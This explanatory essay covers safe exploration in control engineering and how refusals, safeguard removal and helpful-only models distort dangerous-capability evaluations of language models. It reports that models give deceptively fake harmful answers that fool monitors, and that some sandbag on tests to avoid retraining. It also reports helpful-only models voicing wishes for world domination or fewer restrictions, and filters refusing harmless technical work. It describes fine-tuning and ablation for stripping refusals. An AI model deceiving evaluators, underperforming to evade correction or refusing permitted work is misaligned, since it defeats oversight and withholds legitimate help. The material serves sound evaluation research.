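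The engineer takes smaller steps as the temperature nears the limit and never goes past it. If the machine overheats between settings 5 and 7 and runs cool again from 7 upwards, no series of safe tests will reach the cool settings. The engineer's record would be the same if every setting above 5 were catastrophic. More tests inside the safe range can't distinguish these two machines, just as more data from a fixed feedback rule can't distinguish the two reactors.

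*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that needs neither a prior model nor a known safe controller. While the system is still well inside the limits, the algorithm tries inputs to learn quickly which ones move it away from danger. A system that is 10 metres from a boundary and can't move faster than 5 metres per second will take at least two seconds to reach it, which is enough time for 200 measurements at 100 per second. Capone and colleagues prove that if the measurements are frequent enough, the algorithm will find a safe input in time.

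Their proof instead requires the engineer to know a function that measures how far inside the safe region the system is, a maximum speed for the state, and a bound on how irregular the dynamics can be. A safe input must also exist at every state. The result is therefore compatible with the view of Dean and colleagues that a guarantee requires prior knowledge of the system. That knowledge can be a rough model or facts about speed and smoothness.

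### Deciding when to probe

None of these methods accounts for whether a test is worth its cost. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a planner that does, called Dual-gatekeeper. Every time it plans, it generates manoeuvres that would reveal something about the system and pairs each with a backup plan that continues the mission. It keeps a pair only if both plans pass a safety check and the manoeuvre would keep the total predicted cost of exploration within a fixed budget. It then picks the remaining manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty most, with a preference for quick results. If none remain, it continues the mission.

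Naveed and colleagues simulated a small drone with unknown air drag on three obstacle courses, and a racing car on a track with unknown grip. They compared their planner with one that never learns, one that learns only from data it happens to collect (passive), and one that adds a bonus for information to its objective (weighted). The table gives the time to finish in seconds:

| Planner | Drone, course 1 | Drone, course 2 | Drone, course 3 | Car, one lap |
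|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Passive | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
| Weighted | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Most of the improvement came from learning itself, and deliberate probing added less than a second to it in every case. The weighted planner, which probed more, was always slower than the passive one. Flying or driving fast, unlike holding a reactor steady, evidently excites these systems quite well without deliberate probing.

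The safety checks for the drone cover every drag value and disturbance within known bounds. The car's planner instead simulates each plan 1,000 times with random grip and disturbances, and accepts it if the failure rate is low enough. In a test on a slippery track that allowed a failure rate of up to 5%, the chosen plan failed in 22 of 1,000 simulations, so its failure rate was, with high confidence, at most 4.1%. The car exceeded the limit on tyre forces when it carried out the plan. The simulations had drawn grip evenly from 0.45 to about 0.58, but the car's actual grip was 0.45, the worst value in that range, so its real risk may have been well above the simulated average. When the allowed failure rate was 1%, the planner rejected that manoeuvre and the car stayed within its limits for the eight seconds of the test.

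Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, put control and learning into a single calculation. Their method applies to stable linear systems, whose output they describe as a weighted sum of recent inputs. At each step, a computer chooses the sequence of inputs with the lowest value of

predicted tracking error − ω × information gained

among those that keep the output within its limits with high probability. The weight ω determines how much the controller values learning. The controller applies only the first input, updates its beliefs about the coefficients, and repeats the calculation. It needs no earlier data and no known safe controller, only a cautious initial guess about the coefficients, and it moves timidly until it has learned more.

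In simulations, the controller followed its target poorly at first, then much better once it had more observations than unknown coefficients, because each step provides information in only one direction. A version that planned for the worst case learned more slowly than one that planned for the average case. Liu and Khosravi also found that rewarding the controller for gathering information doesn't guarantee that it gathers enough, since some directions may never be excited sufficiently. They therefore add a small random signal to the input and tighten the limits to make room for it. They prove that the uncertainty about every coefficient then eventually falls to zero, however small the signal. For this class of systems, an engineer can learn every coefficient without leaving the safe limits, as long as there is enough time and the limits leave some room for the signal.

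### Learning only what the decision needs

Waiting may be unnecessary, because few decisions depend on every coefficient. Suppose the reactor's engineer wants to switch to the stronger rule u = −1.5y and keep the temperature within 3 degrees of its target. Under that rule, each deviation is multiplied by 0.4 − b, and the switch is safe if b is below about 1.07. With the largest safe test signal from the table, s = 0.5, measuring b with a standard error of 0.01 would take 40,000 minutes, or four weeks. But if b is 0.4, a standard error of 0.17 is enough to put the estimate four standard errors below the threshold, and that takes 144 minutes. If b were 1, the same confidence would take ten days, because b would be much closer to the threshold.

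Liu and Khosravi start from this idea, and in their simulations uncertainty shrank fastest for the coefficients that most influenced the output. Lu and colleagues likewise note that an engineer can stop refining a model in regions the final controller will almost never enter. The racing car example shows the drawback of gathering more information than the task needs. With a heavy bonus for information, the weighted planner narrowed the range of possible grip values by 99.99%, compared with 99.95% for Dual-gatekeeper, but took five seconds longer to finish the lap.

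The saving depends on knowing in advance which decision the tests are for. Whether the reactor runs away with its controller switched off depends on whether b exceeds 1.2, not 1.07. An engineer who stopped testing once it was clear whether b exceeded 1.07 might have to start again to find out whether it exceeds 1.2.

### Does any of this carry over to language models?

An evaluator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release is also checking it against a threshold, and doesn't need an exact score if the model is far above or below it. The methods for probing safely are harder to apply to language models, because each requires knowledge that evaluators of these models lack.

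All of them assume a known class of systems. Naveed and colleagues, for instance, take the drone's equations as given except for one unknown constant, and assume that the planner observes the full state. The situation is almost reversed for language models, because a developer can read every weight but has no equation that turns the weights into a list of what the model can do.

Evaluators also have no equivalent of the rule that one turn of the dial changes the temperature by at most 2 degrees. Changing the form of Bowen and colleagues' chemistry questions could turn answers into refusals, and a jailbreak can turn a refusal into an answer without changing the request itself. An evaluator therefore can't extend a region of safe prompts in steps of known size.

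Unlike a reactor, which responds to a test signal as it would to the same input at any other time, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. The data would then describe only how it behaves when tested.

In one respect, though, evaluators are much better off than control engineers. Dual control is difficult because the engineer has only one plant and must keep it running while studying it. Dean and colleagues rule out earlier methods that restart the system between experiments, since these don't suit a plant that has to stay within limits. A developer, however, can copy a language model exactly, remove the safeguards from the copy, and return it to the same starting point after every test, while the public continues to use the restricted version. The engineer's closest equivalent is a simulation, which depends on the coefficients the engineer is trying to learn.

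A copy also removes the problem of unreachable regions. The evaluator can give it the most dangerous request on the list straight away, without working outwards from harmless ones. A copy with internet access or a recipe for a weapon can still do harm, but the deployed model's restrictions no longer limit the tests. The evaluator still has to think of the right requests, because without a known formula or a smoothness bound, a result on one request guarantees nothing about another.

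## How much do refusals distort measurements of language models?

A developer can find out what a safeguard hides by testing a model with and without it. Outside researchers rarely get an unrestricted copy of a commercial model, so Bowen and colleagues varied the questions instead. They compared models' answers to mild multiple-choice chemistry questions with their replies to the 39 unsafe open-ended requests, using a program to judge whether each reply complied. They tested four models from 2024: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

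| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Complied with open requests | Implied score if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | 7–11% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% | 35–38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | 6–8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | 5–7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, on the assumption that a model answers open requests as accurately as multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who used only the open requests would rate o1 close to Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 did about as well as GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions. The compliance rates are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six replies, but chance is very unlikely to explain GPT-4o's much higher rate of 50%.

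Refusals therefore hide a lot of ability when the questions look dangerous. Harmless-looking substitutes, called proxy questions, recover some of it.

### How much proxy questions recover

Bowen and colleagues also tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model on 55 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which removed most of the refusals. The multiple-choice scores hardly changed, which suggests that unwillingness had not been holding them down. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, scored 64% both before and after fine-tuning, while its refusals of the 39 open requests fell from 46% to 8%.

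Llama 3.1 70B answered 15% of the open requests correctly both before and after the fine-tuning, although it attempted nearly all of them afterward. If it had been as accurate as on the multiple-choice questions, it would have answered about 59% correctly. Picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it, and a quarter of blind guesses are right, so proxy questions may overstate how much usable help a model can give. But the automatic grading is also suspect. It marked 18% of Llama 3.2 3B's responses as correct and 84% as refusals, which adds up to more than 100%. Bowen and colleagues have more confidence in the multiple-choice scores.

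### Four combinations of capability and refusal

To turn such results into decisions, Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether the unrestricted version has dangerous capabilities and whether the released version reliably refuses to use them:

| | Released version reliably refuses | Released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities found** | Probably safe to offer through a company's servers or as downloadable weights | Perhaps safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it deploys a more capable model |
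| **Dangerous capabilities found** | Perhaps safe through the company's servers, if the developer protects the weights and is careful about letting customers fine-tune the model | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

A model's place in the table depends on how much dangerous knowledge is acceptable. If the limit is a score of 60% on the chemistry questions, GPT-4o falls into the worst cell because it exceeds the limit and refuses too little. The o1 model has similar knowledge, so it also counts as dangerous, but it is well guarded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro fall into the safest cell. If the limit is 80%, none of the four models counts as dangerous, though GPT-4o still refuses too little.

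Leaving aside the doubts about multiple choice, a proxy test gives a lower bound on what a model knows. Plain requests give a lower bound on what a determined user could get from it, since they include no jailbreaks. Better testing can therefore move a model towards the worst cell, but will rarely move it away. Bowen and colleagues suggest that, under the 60% limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as downloadable models. That follows only if both lower bounds are close to the true values.

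### The safety gap

With an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, researchers can remove the refusals themselves and compare the two versions. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on mild multiple-choice questions × compliance with dangerous open requests

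The safety gap is the difference in this product between the stripped model and the intact one. The product has the same form as the headline score c × (1 − r) for Models A and B, except that c is measured on one set of questions and r on another.

The accuracy figure comes from nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, such as whether mustard gas is solid, liquid or gaseous at room temperature. To keep refusals out of the score, the software looks up how likely the model's reply is to begin with each of the letters A, B, C and D. It counts the most likely letter as the answer, even if a refusal was more likely than any of the four. To measure compliance, Dombrowski and colleagues generated 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

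They removed refusals in several ways, including fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant replies. The table gives the biology results for that method, with the last two columns calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates:

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Compliance, intact | Effective dangerous capability, intact | Effective dangerous capability, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
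| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

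Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. In the Llama family, it grows from 0.32 for the smallest model to 0.65 for the largest, with a dip at 70B because that model refused less when intact. Larger models have more knowledge, and most refuse at least as reliably as smaller ones, so their intact scores stay near zero while their stripped scores rise.

The Qwen results are worse news for an evaluator who has only the released versions. Among the intact models, the 1.5B version scores 0.50 and the 72B version 0.18, so the model that knows much more looks much less dangerous. Stripping them reverses the order. (The smallest Qwen model is an oddity, since the fine-tuning lowered both its accuracy and its compliance.)

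These figures are only proxies. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that the product will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on mild ones. A model that guessed at random and never refused would also score 0.25. For small models, the accuracy depends heavily on how one measures it. On the same set of chemistry questions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 22% in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues and 40% in this one, although the results for the 8B model agreed to within a percentage point.

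Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B still scored 73% on biology, but the rated quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%.

### The same weights with and without safeguards in 2026

Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' safety reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. They singled out OpenAI's report on o1 as a good example. Anthropic now publishes some comparisons of this kind between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

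On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks that a model carries out on a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 5-point difference is about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. The tasks don't test dangerous capability, and Fable 5.1's lower score probably comes from filters that react to harmless work resembling something risky.

Refusals distort cybersecurity measurements almost completely. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports no such results for Fable 5.1, because its filters fired consistently across all the cybersecurity tests. On most interfaces the older Opus 4.8 then took over, so Fable 5.1's score would have been almost identical to Opus 4.8's.

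Safeguards can make it unclear which of two models performs better, even when they affect few trials. In Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of 324 trials with its safeguards on. The safeguards affected 15 of those trials, or fewer than 5%. Opus 4.8 completed all or part of 11 after a safety refusal, and the filters ended the other four, which Anthropic counted as failures. Depending on what Fable 5.1 would have done in those 15 trials, its score without safeguards could be anywhere from 74.4% to 82.4%. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic tested with the filters off, scored 80.6%, so the results don't show which model is better at these tasks.

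Long tasks make this worse because they give a filter more chances to fire. When Anthropic had teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuild computer programs, the fallback model took under 1% of the turns but at least one turn in 72% of the runs. If each turn had an independent 0.5% chance of setting off a filter, a run of 250 turns would have a 71% chance of doing so at least once. This may partly explain why LatchBio got refusals from Fable 5.1 on all its long tasks.

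Proxy questions also work less well against these filters than they did in 2024. LatchBio reports refusals on nearly all of its biosecurity and therapeutics tasks, and on some tasks with less obvious risks, such as assessing how genetic variants affect a person's response to a drug. Models can refuse multiple-choice questions too. Anthropic lists a multiple-choice virology test among the automated evaluations where refusals tended to lower scores.

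Outside testers have had to choose between two kinds of evaluation, each of which distorts the results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes "pure" evaluations of Fable 5, which try to exclude the influence of Opus 4.8, from "practical" ones, which include refusals and fallbacks. Practical evaluations measure what a customer gets. To measure the underlying model's capability, testers needed Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

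### Refusals that look like answers

Evaluators can at least count the refusals they recognise. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise useless, even when they could simply refuse. They found no apparent cause for this tendency, which varied unpredictably between models of the same family. More capable models produced more convincing fake answers.

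These replies fooled every output-based monitor in the study. Such monitors are programs that read a model's reply and judge whether a jailbreak has worked. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 60, gives fake answers to 30 and real ones to 10. A monitor that looks for compliance will report 40%, four times the true rate, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. A grader with an answer key will find that only 10 of the 40 answers are correct, which makes the model look less knowledgeable than it may be. The same fakes thus exaggerate the danger in a test of safeguards and understate it in a test of capability. (Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, can mislead the second kind of grader in the same way.)

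Panfilov and colleagues had more success looking inside the models with linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state and compare it with a threshold. The probes reliably distinguished the fakes from honest replies. The researchers checked the probes using questions with verifiable answers, and by feeding the probes' directions back into the models to see whether this changed the models' behaviour. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies can't use this method.

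Graders also miss simpler evasions. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether models had refused, with instructions to count even a change of subject as a refusal. It still frequently missed implicit refusals on prompts about bias and toxicity, so the researchers switched to asking whether the reply was biased or toxic. That test doesn't require recognising a refusal, but it can't distinguish a model that dodged the prompt from one that answered it harmlessly.

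A model can also fail without refusing or faking. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that contribute to harmful replies but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. This changed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion. The changed models largely kept their scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, harmful requests often produced incoherent text.

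An evaluator who saw only that text would probably conclude that the models didn't know the answers. But the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful replies. Orgad and colleagues infer that they had disrupted the models' ability to produce harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

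### Models without guardrails that still refuse

Models often still refuse some requests after their safeguards are removed. Bowen and colleagues point out that models kept refusing in some cybersecurity tests that Meta described as run "without guardrails". They also criticise Anthropic's older term "low-refusal" because the company didn't say how often such a model refuses. Anthropic believes that the remaining refusals in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did not significantly affect its conclusions.

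Checking for leftover refusals with the wrong questions can give false reassurance. After Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, it refused only 5% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts, but 21% of the 39 chemistry requests, which made up the test that mattered. A developer who had checked only AdvBench would have thought the model almost free of refusals.

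The measurement also depends on how refusals are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues also used refusal ablation, which edits the weights to erase a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98% of the dangerous biology requests after ablation, compared with 73% after fine-tuning, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.73 after ablation and 0.53 after fine-tuning. The ablated 8B model even scored higher than the fine-tuned 405B model, which scored 0.68 and contains considerably more knowledge. Scores still rise with size when every model is ablated, from 0.38 at 1B to 0.81 at 70B, but comparing models whose refusals were removed in different ways can put them in the wrong order.

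Bowen and colleagues propose as a minimum standard that an unrestricted test version should comply with every request it can fulfill. This is hard to check completely, because a tester who sees a poor answer doesn't always know whether the model could have done better.

Testing a base model, the version before a developer trains it to act as an assistant, does not always avoid refusals. Orgad and colleagues found that the base versions of Qwen models refuse to some extent, and suspect that these versions had gone through at least part of the usual safety training. The refusals may also come from the web text used to train base models, which now includes refusals written by chatbots. Base models are also worse at following instructions, so a low score may reflect a misunderstood question as easily as a refusal or a lack of knowledge.

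## What do prompting and models trained not to refuse recover?

An evaluator can often raise a model's score substantially without changing its weights. The easiest method is to write clearer instructions. For example, a model may describe a solution and leave a human to carry it out, and one sentence in the prompt can correct that. A few worked examples show the model what kind of answer the grader expects.

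Giving the model more attempts is a fair test if an attacker could also keep trying. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts are a sensible way to measure hacking, because an attacker can run each piece of code to see whether it works. Testing 20 recipes for a weapon would be much harder, so for such tasks the evaluator might accept only the model's most common answer, or let another program pick the best one. Repetition also gets past random refusals, but not refusals the model gives every time. A model that refuses at random 90% of the time has an 88% chance of answering at least once in 20 tries.

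Better tools and scaffolds take more engineering, but they can raise scores substantially. Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, without attempting elicitation. Google's Project Naptime then applied basic elicitation techniques and raised the score on one class of these tests from 5% to 100%. An evaluator can check the quality of a scaffold by running it on a public benchmark and comparing its score with those of other people's scaffolds.

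Smaller choices in how a test is set up can also change which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated a multiple-choice virology test to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences between versions meaningful, which implies that gaps of this size between models aren't meaningful either.

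The person writing the prompts also affects the result. Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to try to design a harmful biological agent with Mythos 5.1, and they found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful information. Anthropic also found in chemistry tests of Mythos 5 that users with more expertise got more out of the model.

If a model still refuses after all this, the evaluator can repeat the same steps on a helpful-only version. That version also needs better prompts and tools, since a model that doesn't refuse will still fail if its web browser is broken.

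### METR's procedure for sorting failures

An evaluator can always try another prompt or build another tool, so they need a rule for when to stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, proposed one in 2024. The aim was to estimate what someone could get out of a model with moderate extra work, without the evaluator having to do all of it first.

The evaluator first divides the tasks into a development set, for improving the prompts and scaffold, and a test set, for the final score. The model gets some general training in following instructions and using tools, if it needs it (training on the tasks themselves raises separate problems). It also gets a command line, room to reason in writing, and a way to manage tasks too long for it to read at once. The evaluator then runs the development tasks, reads the transcripts and sorts the failures into three kinds:

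| Kind of failure | Example | Development tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a tool crashes | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, help the model past it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget of text | Fix it without tailoring the fix to these tasks | Leave it, or treat it as spurious |

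A failure is spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and the same easy fix would work on almost any task. METR adds some practical signs. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot the failure, and the model should err in the same direction each time. For example, a line in the prompt might correct a model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks, but a model that errs in both directions probably has poor judgment, which is a real limitation.

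The evaluator can stop improving the setup after dealing with every major type of failure, or after dealing with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. The evaluator then uses the test set to check whether the improvements work on unfamiliar tasks. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has tailored the scaffold to the development tasks.

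How evaluators treat spurious failures can change the final score a lot. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, refuses in 25, crashes in 15 and makes real errors in 20. Its raw score is 40%. If the evaluator counts the refusals and crashes as successes, the score rises to 80%. If the evaluator fixes the problems and reruns those 40 tasks, and the model succeeds in two-thirds of them, as it did in the other 60, the score is 67%.

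Counting refusals as successes is quick and cautious, but it doesn't measure how the model would perform on the items it refused. It would give Model A a score of 98%, the highest value consistent with its record. Only a rerun with a version that answers can show how many of those refusals would have been successes.

At the end, the evaluators write down why each failed run failed. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they have left a large enough safety margin for improvements they haven't thought of. A third party can check the explanations against the transcripts, and another team can try to beat the score. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password, so that the evaluator knows what the procedure should find.

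METR called these recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as described. The sorting seems most likely to go wrong with the subtly false answers that Panfilov and colleagues found. Someone without expertise wouldn't recognise these answers as evasions and would probably count them as real failures.

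Some recent results contain failures that METR would call spurious. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on biology problems. The teams had significant operational trouble, which Anthropic attributes to particular product interfaces and tools and not necessarily to the model's capability. Under METR's procedure, the evaluators would have fixed the tools and had the teams continue or restart. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below Anthropic's higher danger threshold for biology, but he expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures and doubts that this kind of test will give advance warning.

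### Two ways to make a helpful-only model

METR counts refusals as spurious because a small amount of further training can usually remove them. Developers can make a helpful-only model either by removing refusals this way or by leaving out harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harm.

Leaving out refusal training is simplest when a developer trains in stages. If a model first learns to be useful and later learns to refuse, the developer can save a copy before the second stage. But Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train for refusal and other aims together. If each round of training rewards the model both for solving problems and for declining dangerous requests, every saved copy has learned some of each. The developer then has to make a helpful-only model separately, for instance by repeating part of the training without the refusals, at additional cost.

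Some safety training may start earlier still, during pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from a large amount of text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests safety measures at different points in that stage and finds that models refuse fewer harmless requests when the measures start earlier. That gives developers a reason to start early, but the earlier they start, the less trained any copy saved before the measures will be.

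A copy from before any safety training may refuse too, as base models sometimes do. In 2026, AI safety researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes used only harmless maths problems to teach several base models to follow instructions. The models learned to follow instructions on other topics, but some often refused harmful requests.

Fine-tuning or ablation (editing the weights) can remove refusals from a finished model even if the developer trained for several aims together, but it can undo only the behaviour it targets. Some models now learn subtler behaviour than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the safety of a model's answer instead of sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. A model trained this way may respond to a risky question with general information, a warning and a safer alternative. Training it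 to stop refusing might not make it provide the details it left out, and an evaluator could mistake their absence for ignorance.

### What else changes when a model stops refusing

The same researchers tested five helpful-only models that already existed. Three were Anthropic's versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models: Jinx 32B, and an "abliterated" version of Qwen 3.5, whose refusals someone had removed by ablation. All five had faults beyond what their purpose required:

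| Fault | Helpful-only models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Refused some harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 often, Opus 4.5 to some extent |
| Expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen, Sonnet 4 |
| Supported users' delusions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 |
| Deliberately underperformed more than the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |
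| Gave answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line | Jinx and abliterated Qwen, very often |

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts.

Jinx was the most misaligned. On a standard set of eight open-ended questions, it suggested dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. Sonnet 4's helpful-only version gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of these expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that the model could help users better. That wish is a fairly natural extension of what a helpful-only model learns, but it would be worrying in a highly capable system.

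Researchers call this spread from narrow training to unrelated behaviour emergent misalignment, and it doesn't require training on dangerous requests. In *emergent misalignment*, OpenAI describes rewarding its model o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. The model became misaligned more broadly, and the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version. So a helpful-only model may also be more likely than an ordinary one to become misaligned if an evaluator trains it further.

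The results on censorship show how a restriction can outlast the refusals. The researchers asked the models about topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. These are the results with written reasoning turned on:

| Model | Refused | Followed the Party's line | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, ordinary | 21% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, abliterated | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Jinx 32B | 5% | 50% | 45% |
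| Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Abliteration removed every refusal from Qwen 3.5, but the model gave slanted answers instead, and the share of uncensored answers fell from 6.5% to 3.5%. (With reasoning turned off, the share rose from 0.5% to 8.5%.) An evaluator who checked only the refusal rate would have considered the removal a complete success. It isn't known whether the same happens with dangerous knowledge, but an evaluator testing for it could make the same mistake.

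### Is the training to blame?

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how most of these models were made, so the researchers also made their own. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, mixing in maths problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults, including misalignment, regret, support for delusions and a poor response to system prompts that told them to refuse. As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still refused most harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned, so the compliance examples mattered, not just the extra training.

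The amount of misalignment also varied with the source of the examples when the researchers trained one Qwen model on answers from three different models to identical harmful prompts. Another researcher reported, after a week of similar experiments, that plain, neutral answers caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. This result is informal, but it suggests a reason why helpful-only models differ so much.

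To fix this, the researchers taught the model a coherent character instead of just a habit of complying. They wrote a "constitution" that describes how a helpful-only model should behave and why, including that it should obey a system prompt that tells it to refuse. They then trained models on conversations about this constitution and on harmful requests. A fuller version added training on artificial documents based on the constitution.

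This reduced misalignment, expressions of regret and censorship, and the models responded better to instructions to refuse, while they still complied with most harmful requests. They still often supported delusions, despite training meant to reduce this. The fuller version gave the model the most consistent character, but also made it sandbag more on arithmetic tests when it had read that a good score would lead to retraining. Sometimes the models sandbagged without having been given a goal to protect, and invented one in their reasoning. For capability tests, sandbagging may be a worse fault than the ones the documents fixed, so an evaluator might do better with the simpler version.

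### A different model from the one the public gets

A helpful-only model therefore differs from the released model in more than its willingness to answer. If it succeeds at a task, it still has the capability, and the released model very likely does too, since their training was nearly the same. But a failure has one more possible explanation, which is that removing the refusals introduced a new weakness.

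Flattery is one such weakness. Someone trying to design a weapon benefits from an assistant that points out mistakes, and a model that goes along with users' delusions may also go along with a flawed plan. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, experts found that the model gave optimistic plans, dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it, and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the final model too, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version the experts used.

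Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, partly because the model was poorly calibrated and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. If those faults are worse in the helpful-only version, the released weights may be closer to the threshold than they appeared in the expert sessions. But Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final model, which didn't tend to refuse them, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the helpful-only version alone.

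One partial check is to compare the two versions on harmless tasks. Under Bowen and colleagues' definition, an unrestricted test model must do at least about as well as the released one on tasks that neither refuses. A lower score would mean the test version has lost some general ability. An equal score would be reassuring but couldn't rule out differences that appear only on dangerous topics. For Mythos 5, Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the helpful-only and final versions, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

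Helpful-only models are a poor choice for measuring propensity. If Jinx expresses a wish for world domination, evaluators learn very little about the Qwen model it came from. They have to test the released model itself to learn how it tends to behave.

### How Anthropic uses them

According to its 2026 system cards, Anthropic mostly gave human experts earlier helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, with web search and research tools. It also used these versions for automated tests on known biological weapons, and used the final models for tests that didn't provoke refusals. However, in its summary of the risk evaluations for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that they all ran on the final version, which contradicts its detailed account.

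The version of a model that evaluators test can determine whether its score crosses a threshold. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If refusals had lowered its scores by 2%, the first would have fallen below the threshold. No decision depended on the threshold here, because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help with known weapons.

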